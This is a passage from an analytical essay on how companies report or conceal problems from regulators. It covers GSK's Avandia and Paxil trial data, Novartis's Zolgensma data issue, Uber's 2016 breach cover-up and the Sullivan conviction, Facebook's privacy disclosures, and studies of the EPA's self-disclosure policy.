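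Drug makers must send the FDA an annual report on each approved drug, which helps the agency spot safety trends. GSK left Avandia data out of these reports between 2001 and 2007, according to the US Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). The missing data included two studies GSK had run because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart. FDA inspectors had found the omissions in 2007. PharmaTimes' *FDA hits GSK with warning letter over Avandia study data* (2008) reported that GSK had omitted data from 11 studies and had not reported nine others until September 2007, four months after Nissen's paper.

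GSK maintains that it hid nothing. *GlaxoSmithKline Confirms Receipt of FDA Warning Letter on Regulatory Reporting* (2008) pointed out that the company posted trial results on its public register and that the inspectors had found no fault with its reports of individual side effects. GSK (2013) called the omissions inadvertent and said the FDA had found that they did not affect its assessment of Avandia's safety. Prosecutors accepted that the FDA had received the data in other forms.

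The defence is plausible about motive, since a company that wanted to keep Avandia results from the FDA would be unlikely to post them online. But for six years GSK left out information that it had to report. An FDA reviewer who relied on the annual reports would have had an incomplete picture of a drug that millions of people took.

The case also shows that a company's openness in one form does not guarantee openness in another. From late 2004, anyone at the FDA could have compared GSK's annual reports with the list of trials on the company's website, but apparently nobody did so until the 2007 inspection. Similarly, NHTSA did not follow up on the claims missing from Honda's reports.

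### What GSK shared after 2012

The plea also required GSK to publish all its studies in humans and their final protocols, and to keep commercial staff out of decisions about what to publish. A separate five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general also covered its research practices and let the company recover bonuses from executives involved in serious misconduct. GSK's board had to certify each year that the compliance programme was working.

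In February 2013 GSK made a promise that was not among the Justice Department's conditions. It backed AllTrials, a campaign for the publication of every clinical trial, and said it would publish the full reports of trials of its approved medicines, going back to the company's formation. In May it opened a website where researchers could request anonymised records of individual patients, and an independent panel reviewed the requests.

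These commitments and the older register gave outsiders a lot of data. The Avandia records are the best example, since GSK gave Wallach and colleagues data that could have confirmed the charge against its own drug. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used the register to analyze a complete set of GSK's placebo-controlled Paxil trials, published or not, and found only a modest benefit over placebo.

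Study 329 was a harder test, because it had caused the scandal. In July 2013 a team led by Jon Jureidini, a child psychiatrist at the University of Adelaide, announced that it would re-analyse the trial and publish a corrected account. It started from more than 6,000 pages of SmithKline Beecham's internal report, which GSK had released because of the 2004 settlement.

The report lacked an unknown number of pages of case report forms, the records that doctors fill in for each patient during a trial, according to PharmaGossip (2013), a blog that copied an account from the medical journal *The BMJ*. When the team asked for the forms, GSK's chief medical officer told Jureidini to submit an analysis plan and sign a data-sharing agreement. Jureidini at first refused because the team meant to follow the plan that the company's statisticians had written in the 1990s. He relented and sent a plan on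 28 October, and GSK approved it on 4 December.

The team could then view the data only through a remote desktop that GSK controlled, and could not download the records. Jureidini and Nardo (2014) complained publicly about the arrangement in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*. Reading the forms was so slow that the team got through only about a third of them in around a thousand hours. The 2015 re-analysis therefore drew on original forms for 34 per cent of the 275 participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*.

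That was enough to change the result. The team reclassified some side effects, including suicidal behaviour that the company had recorded under milder terms such as "mood lability", and concluded that Paxil was neither safe nor effective for adolescents with depression. Jureidini had previously examined Study 329 documents for lawyers who were suing GSK, so he was not a neutral party. But prosecutors had also concluded that the trial failed to show a benefit. The journal that published the 2001 article had neither corrected nor retracted it when Doshi (2015) reviewed the affair for *The BMJ*.

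GSK deserves some credit for giving its critics the records they needed to discredit a study it had once used to sell a drug, which few companies have done. But it also set terms that made their work slower and less complete. Patient privacy is a good reason for some of those terms, but it doesn't explain why people checking GSK's work should have needed the company's approval for their analysis plan.

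### Novartis, from Diovan to Zolgensma

Novartis marketed Diovan, a blood pressure drug, in Japan partly by citing university studies that seemed to show it also prevented strokes and heart disease. A Novartis employee had worked on the statistics, but the papers listed him under a university's name. Two major journals retracted the main studies in 2013 after investigators found problems with the data. In 2017 a Tokyo court found that the employee had manipulated data, but acquitted him and Novartis's Japanese unit because academic papers did not count as advertising under the law they were charged with breaking.

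GSK had escaped prosecution in Britain over Paxil for a similar reason. Prosecutors investigated whether it delayed telling the medicines regulator about the risks to under-18s, but decided that the law of the time was too weak to support a conviction, according to The Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*. In both Britain and Japan, a company could mislead doctors about a drug without breaking a law that prosecutors could enforce. Novartis apologised for Diovan and promised reforms. In 2015 Japan's health ministry ordered its Japanese unit to suspend business for 15 days for failing to report side effects of other drugs.

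In 2018 Novartis bought AveXis, an American company developing Zolgensma. Zolgensma is a one-time gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that can kill infants. AveXis had already applied for FDA approval when, in mid-March 2019, it received an allegation that someone had manipulated data in the application. The data came from mouse tests of the product's strength.

AveXis investigated the allegation but did not tell the FDA about the manipulation until 28 June. The agency had already approved Zolgensma on 24 May, about ten weeks after the allegation, and Novartis had priced it at about $2.1 million.

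The FDA made the matter public on 6 August, saying AveXis had known of the problem before the approval and that the agency might seek civil or criminal penalties. It left Zolgensma on the market because the manipulated data were a small part of the application and the trials in patients still supported the treatment. Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, said the company had wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give the FDA a full account, and denied that the pending approval had affected the timing. AveXis dismissed the scientists it held responsible, one of whom denied any wrongdoing. In March 2020 the FDA closed the case without a penalty.

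GM also wanted a complete explanation before it reported its ignition switch defect. In both cases, the delay kept the regulator from making a decision when it could have hurt the company most. AveXis could have told the FDA in March that it had received a serious allegation and was investigating, and let the agency decide whether to wait. Narasimhan's account may be honest, but it does not explain why a full report was better than an early warning followed by a full report.

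Like Cruise at GM, AveXis was a recent purchase with its own managers, so the lessons of Diovan may never have reached it. But Novartis's senior managers knew of the allegation before the approval and could have insisted on telling the FDA.

### A duty to publish and a promise to be open

In September 2019 Novartis promised to tell the FDA within five business days of receiving a credible allegation about the integrity of data in a pending application. Under that rule the agency would have heard about the Zolgensma allegation in March, two months before it approved the treatment. The promise is much better than the company's earlier practice, but Novartis decides whether an allegation is credible, and nobody outside the company learns about those it dismisses. The FDA cannot fine Novartis for breaking the promise itself.

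The New York order left GSK much less to decide. It covered every trial after a fixed date, whatever the results, and the deadline for a marketed drug ran from the last observation of the last patient, which is not a matter of opinion. Outsiders can also check compliance, because a trial has patients, doctors and often an entry in another registry, so someone may notice if its results never appear. The attorney general who had sued could go back to court to enforce the order.

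The order was weak because it let GSK decide which trials from before December 2000 were important enough to post, and required it to publish only summaries. In 2013 GSK promised access to the records of individual patients, and those records showed how much the summaries had missed. But GSK could still set the conditions for access, as the Study 329 team found.

GSK told Kondro in 2004 that it intended to keep the register permanently, and the company kept it running after the ten-year order ended in 2014. This is some of the best evidence that GSK's openness outlasted the punishment. The evidence is weaker because, by then, a 2007 American law required drug companies to post the results of many trials on a government website.

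In 2010 the FDA proposed a similar duty for suspect data. The rule would have given companies 45 days to report suspected falsification, but the FDA had not adopted it by 2019. Under the rule, AveXis would have had to report the allegation by about the end of April, more than three weeks before the FDA approved Zolgensma.

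## Uber and Facebook after privacy settlements

Unlike AveXis, which had no legal deadline for telling the FDA about its suspect data, Uber was under a direct legal demand to report data breaches when hackers stole about 57 million of its user records in 2016. Uber paid the hackers to keep quiet. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Facebook was under an FTC order in 2015 when it learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, but it did not confirm this publicly until 2018.

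### Uber's second breach

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code that Uber had left publicly available on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The hacker used the key to take personal information on about 50,000 people, mostly drivers, from Uber's data store at Amazon Web Services. Uber disclosed the breach, and in May 2015 the FTC sent it a written demand for details of any other unauthorised access to personal data.

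Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, had joined Uber as chief security officer the month before, and he supervised its answers to the FTC. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath about how Uber protected its data. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say that they had stolen a large amount of Uber data and wanted money, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. They had broken into Uber's private GitHub account, found keys there and used them as the first hacker had. The unencrypted files included more than 25 million names with email addresses and 600,000 names with driver's licence numbers, according to the FTC (2018).

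The FTC's investigation made this breach more damaging for Uber to admit, because the breach repeated a failure the FTC was already examining and undermined what Uber had said about encryption. The Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* reports that Sullivan wrote that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions". In the simple model of reporting, the investigation raised C, the cost of a known failure. It did not raise the chance of discovery much, because the FTC relied on Uber to tell it about new breaches.

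### A ransom presented as a reward

Many technology companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers who find a security flaw and report it privately so that the company can fix it. The rules forbid researchers from taking customers' data and demanding money to delete it. Uber nevertheless used its bounty programme to pay the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin in December 2016, in return for deleting the data and signing a non-disclosure agreement.

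The agreement described the hack as research into vulnerabilities and falsely stated that the hackers had not taken or stored any data. They first signed with pseudonyms, but Uber identified them in January 2017 and had them sign again under their real names. Calling the payment a bounty disguised a ransom as an ordinary expense, and the false statement gave Uber a document saying that there had been no theft to report.

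Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement, but not its general counsel or the lawyers dealing with the FTC. He told a subordinate that people outside the security group should hear that "this investigation does not exist". In August 2017 the FTC announced a settlement over the 2014 breach without knowing about the later one. The hackers, meanwhile, had broken into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to extort money from it too.

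### Disclosure by new managers

Kalanick resigned in June 2017. Uber's board hired an outside law firm to investigate the security team, and the firm discovered the breach, according to Mintz (2018). When the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked Sullivan what had happened, Sullivan said the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired him and announced the breach in November 2017, about a year after Uber learned of it.

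Uber's new managers deserve credit for telling regulators and the public about a breach that was still secret. They also had less to lose than Kalanick's team, because they could blame the concealment on people who had left. If they had kept quiet, they would have become responsible for it too. The law firm also knew about the breach, which made it harder to keep secret.

Uber still faced heavy penalties after its disclosure. It paid $148 million to the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and the FTC replaced its settlement with a stricter one, which became final in October 2018. The new settlement required Uber to give the FTC every outside audit of its privacy programme, not only the first. Uber also had to keep its bug bounty records for five years, which would make another ransom disguised as a bounty easier to find.

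Uber's new duty to report breaches is narrow. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Uber to report an incident only when another law requires it to notify some other American government body, and Uber then has ten days from that notice to tell the FTC. Uber does not have to report a breach that no other law covers, or a near miss in which an intruder took no personal information. But it can no longer notify a state of a breach without also telling the FTC, and each violation of the order can bring a civil penalty.

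Federal prosecutors chose not to charge Uber. In July 2022 the company admitted that its staff had concealed its 2016 data breach from the FTC. The Justice Department's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* credits the new managers' prompt investigation and disclosure, although this came a year late for the company.

### The case against Sullivan

A San Francisco jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious federal crime and concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Orrick said that Kalanick, whom prosecutors never charged, was at least as culpable.

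On appeal, Sullivan argued that the bug bounty agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access to Uber's data, so there was no longer a felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) rejected this because a person must have permission at the moment of access. The judges noted that retroactive permission would also help extortionists, who could steal data and then demand immunity as part of the deal. They added that an honest attempt to authorise the access would have described it accurately instead of leaving out the download.

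Sullivan also argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The court upheld the conviction because Uber had that duty and he had caused it to stay silent. An executive can therefore go to prison for a company's failure to report even if only the company had a duty to do so. The judges confirmed their decision in November 2025, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

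Security executives disagreed about how the case would affect their profession. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* reports that Orrick received 186 letters, at least one of them signed by more than 50 security chiefs, and that many warned people would be afraid to do their jobs. Orrick thought the writers had misunderstood the facts. Sullivan's own lawyer told the court that companies were changing their policies to "err on the side of disclosure". Because the lawyer wanted a light sentence, he had a reason to say that companies had already learned from the case, so his remark is weak evidence about what they actually did.

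### Uber's 2022 breach

Uber suffered another serious hack on 15 September 2022, while Sullivan was on trial and less than two months after the company signed its agreement with prosecutors. The attacker probably bought a contractor's password, then sent login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor approved one. After gaining wider access, the attacker announced the hack to Uber's staff on the company's Slack.

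| | 2016 breach | 2022 breach |
|---|---|---|
| What the hackers wanted | Money for silence | Attention, according to researchers who talked to the attacker |
| Who soon knew | The hackers, Kalanick and a small group at Uber | Staff across the company, security researchers and reporters |
| Time before Uber told the public | About a year | About three and a half hours after it warned its staff |
| Uber's first account | A contract stating falsely that the hackers took no data | A two-sentence notice of a "cybersecurity incident" |
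| Fuller account | November 2017, from new managers | Four days later |

Uber texted its employees at about 3 p.m. in California, according to *Uber employees are being barraged with obscene images in a major hack* (Robison, 2022). Its first public notice went out at 6:25 p.m., after the *New York Times* had reported the hack (Daily Maverick, 2022). The attacker had also used Uber's bug bounty account to contact outside researchers and send them screenshots. The breach was already public by the time Uber spoke, so the short lag is almost no evidence of whether the company was being honest.

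The details Uber volunteered are more informative. In its *Security update* (2022), Uber explained how the attacker got in and said the attacker had downloaded internal messages, had accessed or downloaded invoice information, and could see reports of security flaws. It named the hacking group it suspected and said it had found no sign of access to customer data. Uber had been less forthcoming the day after the hack, when it did not answer reporters who asked whether the attacker had reached customer data and whether Uber encrypted that data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Uber services are operational following a major data breach* (2022).

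Uber's conduct was plainly better than in 2016, but the attacker publicized the breach, so the case is a poor test of whether the company would report one it could have kept quiet.

### What Facebook knew about Cambridge Analytica

The FTC's 2012 order barred Facebook from misleading users about their privacy and required it to have a reasonable privacy programme. At that time, an app could collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. An academic researcher built a personality test that collected this data and, against Facebook's rules, passed it to Cambridge Analytica, which used it in political advertising.

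- **December 2015:** *The Guardian* reported that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using data on millions of Facebook users. Within days the researcher and Cambridge Analytica privately confirmed to Facebook that he had transferred personality profiles, according to Governance Intelligence. Facebook told them to delete the data.
- **2016 to early 2018:** Facebook warned investors that someone "may" misuse its users' data, as if no one had. It told reporters who asked about Cambridge Analytica that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing.
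- **16 March 2018:** Facebook announced that it had suspended Cambridge Analytica. The next day, newspapers published a former insider's account of what the consultancy had done with the data.

Facebook made its announcement in March 2018, about 27 months after a newspaper reported the central allegation. The announcement formally counts as a self-report, but Facebook knew that newspapers were about to publish. A month later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that the company had not informed the FTC in 2015 because it considered the matter closed once Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted the data.

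The 2012 order also required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, the period in which Facebook confirmed the transfer, found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The assessments did not bring the transfer to the FTC's attention.

### The 2019 penalties

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, which was about a month's revenue and almost 20 times the previous largest privacy penalty. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by continuing to share the data of users' friends with apps, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. On the same day Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle the misleading statements to investors, without admitting or denying them. According to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for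 Misleading Investors* (2019), Facebook had no procedure for two years for getting the results of its investigation to the people who wrote its public filings.

The new order lasts 20 years and tries to make it harder for Facebook to keep a problem inside the company:

- Facebook must document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and send the record to the FTC and an outside assessor within 30 days of discovering it.
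- The assessor must gather facts independently and may not rely mainly on what managers say.
- Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and a false certificate exposes him to civil and criminal penalties.
- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and only that committee can remove the privacy compliance officers.

Facebook's order, unlike Uber's, applies whether or not another law requires a report. But it concerns only privacy, so it does not cover research showing that a product harms its users in other ways.

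Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did little to change the business model behind the violations, as quoted in Newsweek Pakistan's *Federal body says penalty is largest ever imposed on any company*. His complaint was more about how Facebook uses data than whether it reports incidents, but a company that earns its money by collecting personal data will keep having incidents to report.

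### Two notices under the European deadline

The EU's 72-hour rule for reporting data breaches took effect in May 2018, two months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and required Facebook to report breaches to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. That September, the company happened to deal with two separate problems on the same day.

On 25 September 2018 Facebook determined that an unusual rise in activity, which had begun 11 days earlier, was an attack. A flaw in a feature that showed users how their profile looked to others had let attackers steal the digital tokens that keep people logged in. Facebook told the Irish regulator within the deadline and announced the attack on 28 September. It first estimated that 50 million accounts were affected, then cut the figure to about 30 million two weeks later. The regulator complained at once that the notice lacked detail. In December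 2024 it fined Facebook's parent, Meta, €251 million, but only €11 million of that was for an incomplete notice and poor records of the breach, and the rest was for the flawed design.

Also on 25 September, Facebook fixed a fault that had let apps see photos that up to 6.8 million people had not chosen to share with them. It told the regulator on 22 November, 58 days later, and the public in mid-December. Facebook said it had needed time to establish whether the fault was a reportable breach, and that it had met the 72-hour deadline after concluding that it was.

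Facebook acted as if the European reporting deadline ran only from when the company reached a conclusion, as the American deadline for car defects does. It may have had a real question to settle, because a fault that exposes photos doesn't prove that anyone took them. But Facebook reported the token attack in three days. That attack had forced it to log out about 90 million people, which the public was bound to notice, while outsiders were unlikely to discover the photo fault.

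### Scraped data and the decision not to notify

In April 2021 someone posted the phone numbers and other details of about 533 million Facebook users on a hacking forum, where anyone could get them for free. The data came from a tool that found a user's friends by matching phone numbers from an address book. Outsiders had fed it huge lists of numbers and recorded which accounts matched, a practice called scraping. Facebook said it had found and fixed this flaw in August 2019.

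Facebook did not notify the people affected and said it had no plans to. It argued that it could not be sure whom to notify, that the information had been public on people's profiles, and that users could do nothing about it. The last argument is weak, since people who know that criminals have their names and phone numbers can be warier of fraudulent calls. Much of the profile data was public, but the link between a profile and a phone number often was not.

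The Irish regulator said that Facebook had not contacted it when the data appeared. Years earlier, Facebook had told the regulator that scraping through the phone lookup took place before the European rules took effect, and had chosen not to report the scraping as a breach. Some of the records posted in 2021 appeared to be newer. In November 2022 the regulator fined Meta €265 million for designing the tools badly, not for staying silent. In an internal email sent to a Belgian journalist by mistake, Facebook said it expected more scraping and wanted people to see it as a normal problem across the industry, which suggests a public relations reason for its position.

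Facebook could have told its users in 2019. If it should have, then not telling them was concealment by the definition used for the other companies. Facebook missed no deadline that a regulator enforced. But even after the $5 billion penalty, when it was unclear whether Facebook had to report, it still acted as if it didn't.

### Haugen's leak and the later research allegations

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021, and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress. They included research on teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owns. Facebook researchers wrote on one slide that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure concerned girls who already had body image problems, and that teenagers said Instagram helped them with most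 of the issues in the survey.

In October 2021 Zuckerberg, defending Facebook's research programme, wrote to employees that attacking companies for studying their own impact would teach them that it was safer not to look. Arlen and others had modelled the same incentive.

Four current and former Meta employees told Congress in 2025 that the company had responded in much that way. According to the documents they disclosed, which the *Washington Post* reported on in September, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, about six weeks after the leak. Its lawyers suggested that researchers either involve a lawyer, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or write about their findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal". Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said his manager had told him to delete a recording in which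 a German teenager said someone had sexually propositioned his ten-year-old brother in Meta's virtual reality.

Meta said the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said its virtual reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

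Neither reply fully answers the allegations. A count of approved studies does not show how many proposals the lawyers stopped or what they removed from the results. Privacy law may well have required Meta to delete a recording, but Meta could still have kept an anonymous note of the incident. However, the employees chose which documents to disclose.

Haugen's leak may not have been the cause, either. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 allege that in 2020, a year before the leak, Meta stopped a study after people who had given up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

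### How privilege limits what outsiders can learn

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Courts and regulators normally can't force either of them to reveal these communications. In the United States the privilege covers companies as well as people, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) it can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers. It is meant to let clients speak frankly so that lawyers can tell them how to obey the law. Without it, a manager might not ask a lawyer whether a fault must be reported.

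Attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. If a company's tests show that a brake fails, an opponent can still ask in court whether it fails, but he has to know enough to ask. Copying a lawyer into an email makes it privileged only if someone is seeking or giving legal advice. The crime-fraud exception removes the protection when a client uses the advice to commit or hide a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied that exception to some advice Meta's lawyers had given researchers studying harm to teenagers. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that no one had deleted any findings.

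Suppose a company wants to know how often strangers harass children in its app. A researcher surveys 1,000 children, and 200 report harassment. If she writes this up plainly, a court or a leaker may later make the report public. If a lawyer commissions the survey to obtain legal advice, the company can try to withhold the report, and outsiders may see only an entry in a list of privileged documents. If the lawyer advises her to write that "some participants had negative interactions", even a leaked copy would not reveal that one in five reported harassment. If the lawyer persuades her to drop the question, no one learns the figure, including the company's own engineers.

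Each step leaves less for outsiders to find, and the last also leaves less for the company to fix. A company that records less will look more honest by some tests, because fewer documents will contradict its public statements. GM's 2008 training on which words to avoid worked the same way. A regulator can limit this in a settlement, as NHTSA did when it barred Fiat Chrysler from claiming privilege over its auditor's findings.

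### Why the companies behaved differently

New leadership helped Uber because Khosrowshahi could disclose the breach without admitting any wrongdoing of his own. Zuckerberg ran Facebook before, during and after Cambridge Analytica and controls most of its voting shares, so a full account would have had to cover his own decisions. But new leadership isn't always enough, as Mitsubishi kept hiding defects after its president resigned in 2000.

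During the 2022 hack, Uber's staff also knew that a colleague was on criminal trial. No one at Facebook faced charges over Cambridge Analytica, although the 2019 order made Zuckerberg personally liable if he signs a false certificate. Lawmakers can include personal liability in a reporting rule. It gives managers less reason to hide a breach they know about, but may give them more reason to avoid learning of one.

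Fixed deadlines had the most effect on events that were hard to dispute, such as the theft of login tokens. They had little effect where Facebook could argue over whether something was a breach, and no deadline applied to a worrying survey result.

Leaks, or the fear of them, can also lead a company to disclose an incident sooner but put less of its research in writing. Uber had little reason to delay disclosure in 2022 because the attacker had already told the newspapers. If the 2025 allegations are right, Haugen's leak revealed more about Instagram than Facebook had ever volunteered, but it also made later researchers less likely to have such clear evidence to leak.

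## What studies of many companies find

The companies in these histories are well known because something went wrong there more than once. A company that was punished, changed its ways and had no further scandal isn't investigated again, so famous cases can make punishment look less effective than it is. Suppose regulators punish 100 companies for hiding a fault, and 60 become more open while 40 do not. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second later have another scandal, 26 companies make the news again, and 20 of them are companies that did not change, even though most of the punished companies did. This is selection bias, which arises when the cases people can study differ from the ones they can't. It can also make punishment look more effective than it is, because a company that only learned to hide its faults better also drops out of the news.

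Researchers reduce this bias by studying every company of a certain kind, famous or not. They then face another problem, the return to average. Regulators usually punish a company after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows whether or not the company is punished. If 1,000 identical factories each had two toxic spills a year on average, purely by chance, about 53 of them would have five or more in any one year. If the regulator fined those 53, their spills would fall from about 5.4 each to about two the next year, a drop of more than 60 per cent, even if the fines had no effect.

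Reporting delays have the same problem. GM's ignition switch defect became a criminal case because the delay was extreme, so almost any later delay would look short by comparison. The best way to correct for this is to compare punished companies with unpunished companies that had an equally bad year.

### Which companies turn themselves in

Much of the evidence on self-reporting comes from pollution because of the Audit Policy, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 1995. The policy reduces or waives penalties for facilities that disclose and correct their own violations. To get the full benefit, a facility must find the violation through its own systematic checks, disclose it in writing within 21 days and usually correct it within 60. It must also come forward before a regulator would probably have found the problem. In return, the EPA gives a loose assurance that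 it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy from 1997 to 2003, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007).

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) examined which facilities disclosed their own violations to the EPA. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or an enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled out their industry or region for attention. For example, the agency told small steel mills that they could report violations before it and the states stepped up inspections. Facilities were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

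Both results fit the simple model of reporting. Recent enforcement makes discovery seem more likely, and immunity reduces the penalty for disclosing. But an inspection may also prompt a facility to look harder at its own operations and so find more violations to report. The 21-day limit makes this explanation more plausible, since a facility that had known about a violation for a year without reporting it would not qualify for the policy. The disclosures are therefore better evidence of whether companies look for problems than of whether they report violations they have long known about.

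Findings on whether inspections encourage disclosure are mixed. Stretesky and Gabriel found that companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to disclose violations of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. They compared companies that disclosed violations with companies whose violations regulators had uncovered. Stretesky's later paper, *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared disclosers with a control group and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made disclosure more likely. Because the results depend on the comparison group, the link between enforcement and disclosure is likely but not settled.

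The policy also reached few companies. In 2005 about 1,500 facilities disclosed violations under it, while the EPA regulated roughly 1.1 million.

### Whether the disclosers improved

A facility that discloses a violation might be reforming, or it might be seeking goodwill. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this by counting accidents at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that disclosed with others in the same industry that had not disclosed but had exactly the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. Because the comparison facilities had equally bad years, this matching is a good defence against mistaking a return to average for reform. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed, and the researchers followed them from two years before the disclosure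 to five years after.

They counted "one-time releases" of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, at the facilities that had to report them. These releases happen outside normal operations, and regular internal audits should prevent some of them. The table shows the change at disclosers relative to the matched facilities.

| Disclosing facilities | Accidental releases | Inspections by regulators |
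|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one recent violation or enforcement action | 7% fewer, which could easily be chance | No detectable change |

A 20 per cent fall meant about 0.35 fewer releases a year, at facilities that had averaged 1.7. A "clean record" meant no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it.

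The bottom row matters most for a company that has just been through a scandal, because such a company has a bad record by definition. Facilities with bad records disclosed violations too, but their accidents did not measurably decline. The gap between the two groups is uncertain, because a gap this large would turn up about 6 per cent of the time even if disclosure had affected both groups' releases equally. Most Clean Air Act violations are far milder than hiding a deadly fault, so the comparison with GM or Boeing is loose.

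The results also call for caution because matching makes facilities alike in their past records but not in their plans. A manager who had already decided to clean up might disclose a violation as part of that effort. The facilities also reported their own releases, so a fall could mean that they had fewer accidents or admitted fewer. The second seems less likely, since better audits should lead a facility to find and report more.

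The published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reported that facilities that disclosed their own violations improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. It concluded that regulators were right to inspect these facilities less. Compliance is a less convincing measure than accidents, because inspectors who visit a facility less often have fewer chances to find violations.

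Regulators disagreed about how to treat a company that came forward. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of it, while another said that a facility with one mistake probably had others. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to see a disclosure as a red flag. Among facilities that disclosed, inspections fell for those with clean records and did not detectably change for the rest. This is mildly reassuring for a company that fears a disclosure will be used against it, as Boeing might after prosecutors cited the false stamps it had reported.

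Rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections may be fair, but it also weakens the pressure that seems to have prompted the disclosure. In a 2010 paper in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Short and Toffel studied Clean Air Act facilities using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were again less likely to follow through. The best results therefore came from steady inspection of facilities that had volunteered, whereas a company that signs a consent order to end a prosecution does so under threat of punishment.

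Other voluntary programmes have done worse. Most studies that Toffel and Short reviewed found that joining one did little to improve a company's compliance or performance, and some found that performance declined. Joining often requires very little, so companies with good and bad habits can both join. Admitting a violation is riskier, which makes it a better sign of a company's intentions, although the facilities with poor records took that risk too.

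Outside checks have a somewhat better record. In the 1990s the US Department of Labor encouraged clothing brands to monitor their sewing contractors in Los Angeles. Toffel and Short cite two studies of this monitoring. Esbenshade found it erratic in a qualitative study, while Weil found in a statistical one that monitored contractors broke minimum wage law less often and less seriously. The brands could presumably switch contractors, whereas a monitor at GM or Fiat Chrysler worked for a regulator or prosecutor whose authority would expire.

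### What the disclosers admitted

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy were typically relatively minor and more often concerned reporting than emissions. This made the track record for which the EPA had praised the policy look less impressive. In the 2004 version, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that companies kept quiet about significant violations because disclosing them was not in their interest, and that some may have disclosed minor violations to distract regulators from larger ones.

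The policy explains part of this pattern because it excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or might have presented an imminent and substantial danger. A company hiding a serious danger therefore had little to gain from it, and researchers cannot learn from the policy's records how companies treat the kind of failure that causes a scandal.

Reporting violations are also more serious than they sound. Failing to file a report on toxic emissions counts as "paperwork", but neighbours and regulators rely on such reports. Fiat Chrysler's failure to report death and injury claims was also a paperwork violation in this sense. A company that admits it left something out of its reports is being more honest about its reporting, even if it had no leak to disclose. These disclosures are better evidence of openness than the word "minor" suggests, but much weaker evidence that companies volunteer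 their worst problems.

The number of disclosures rose until 2002, fell sharply in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then fell again for two years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. In August 2008 the EPA announced two initiatives that it hoped would reverse the decline and draw out violations that were actually harming people. Changes in what the EPA was targeting seem a likelier cause of the swings in disclosures than a general change in corporate honesty, since the agency ran special programmes for particular industries and regions.

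### When announcing an investigation encourages a cover-up

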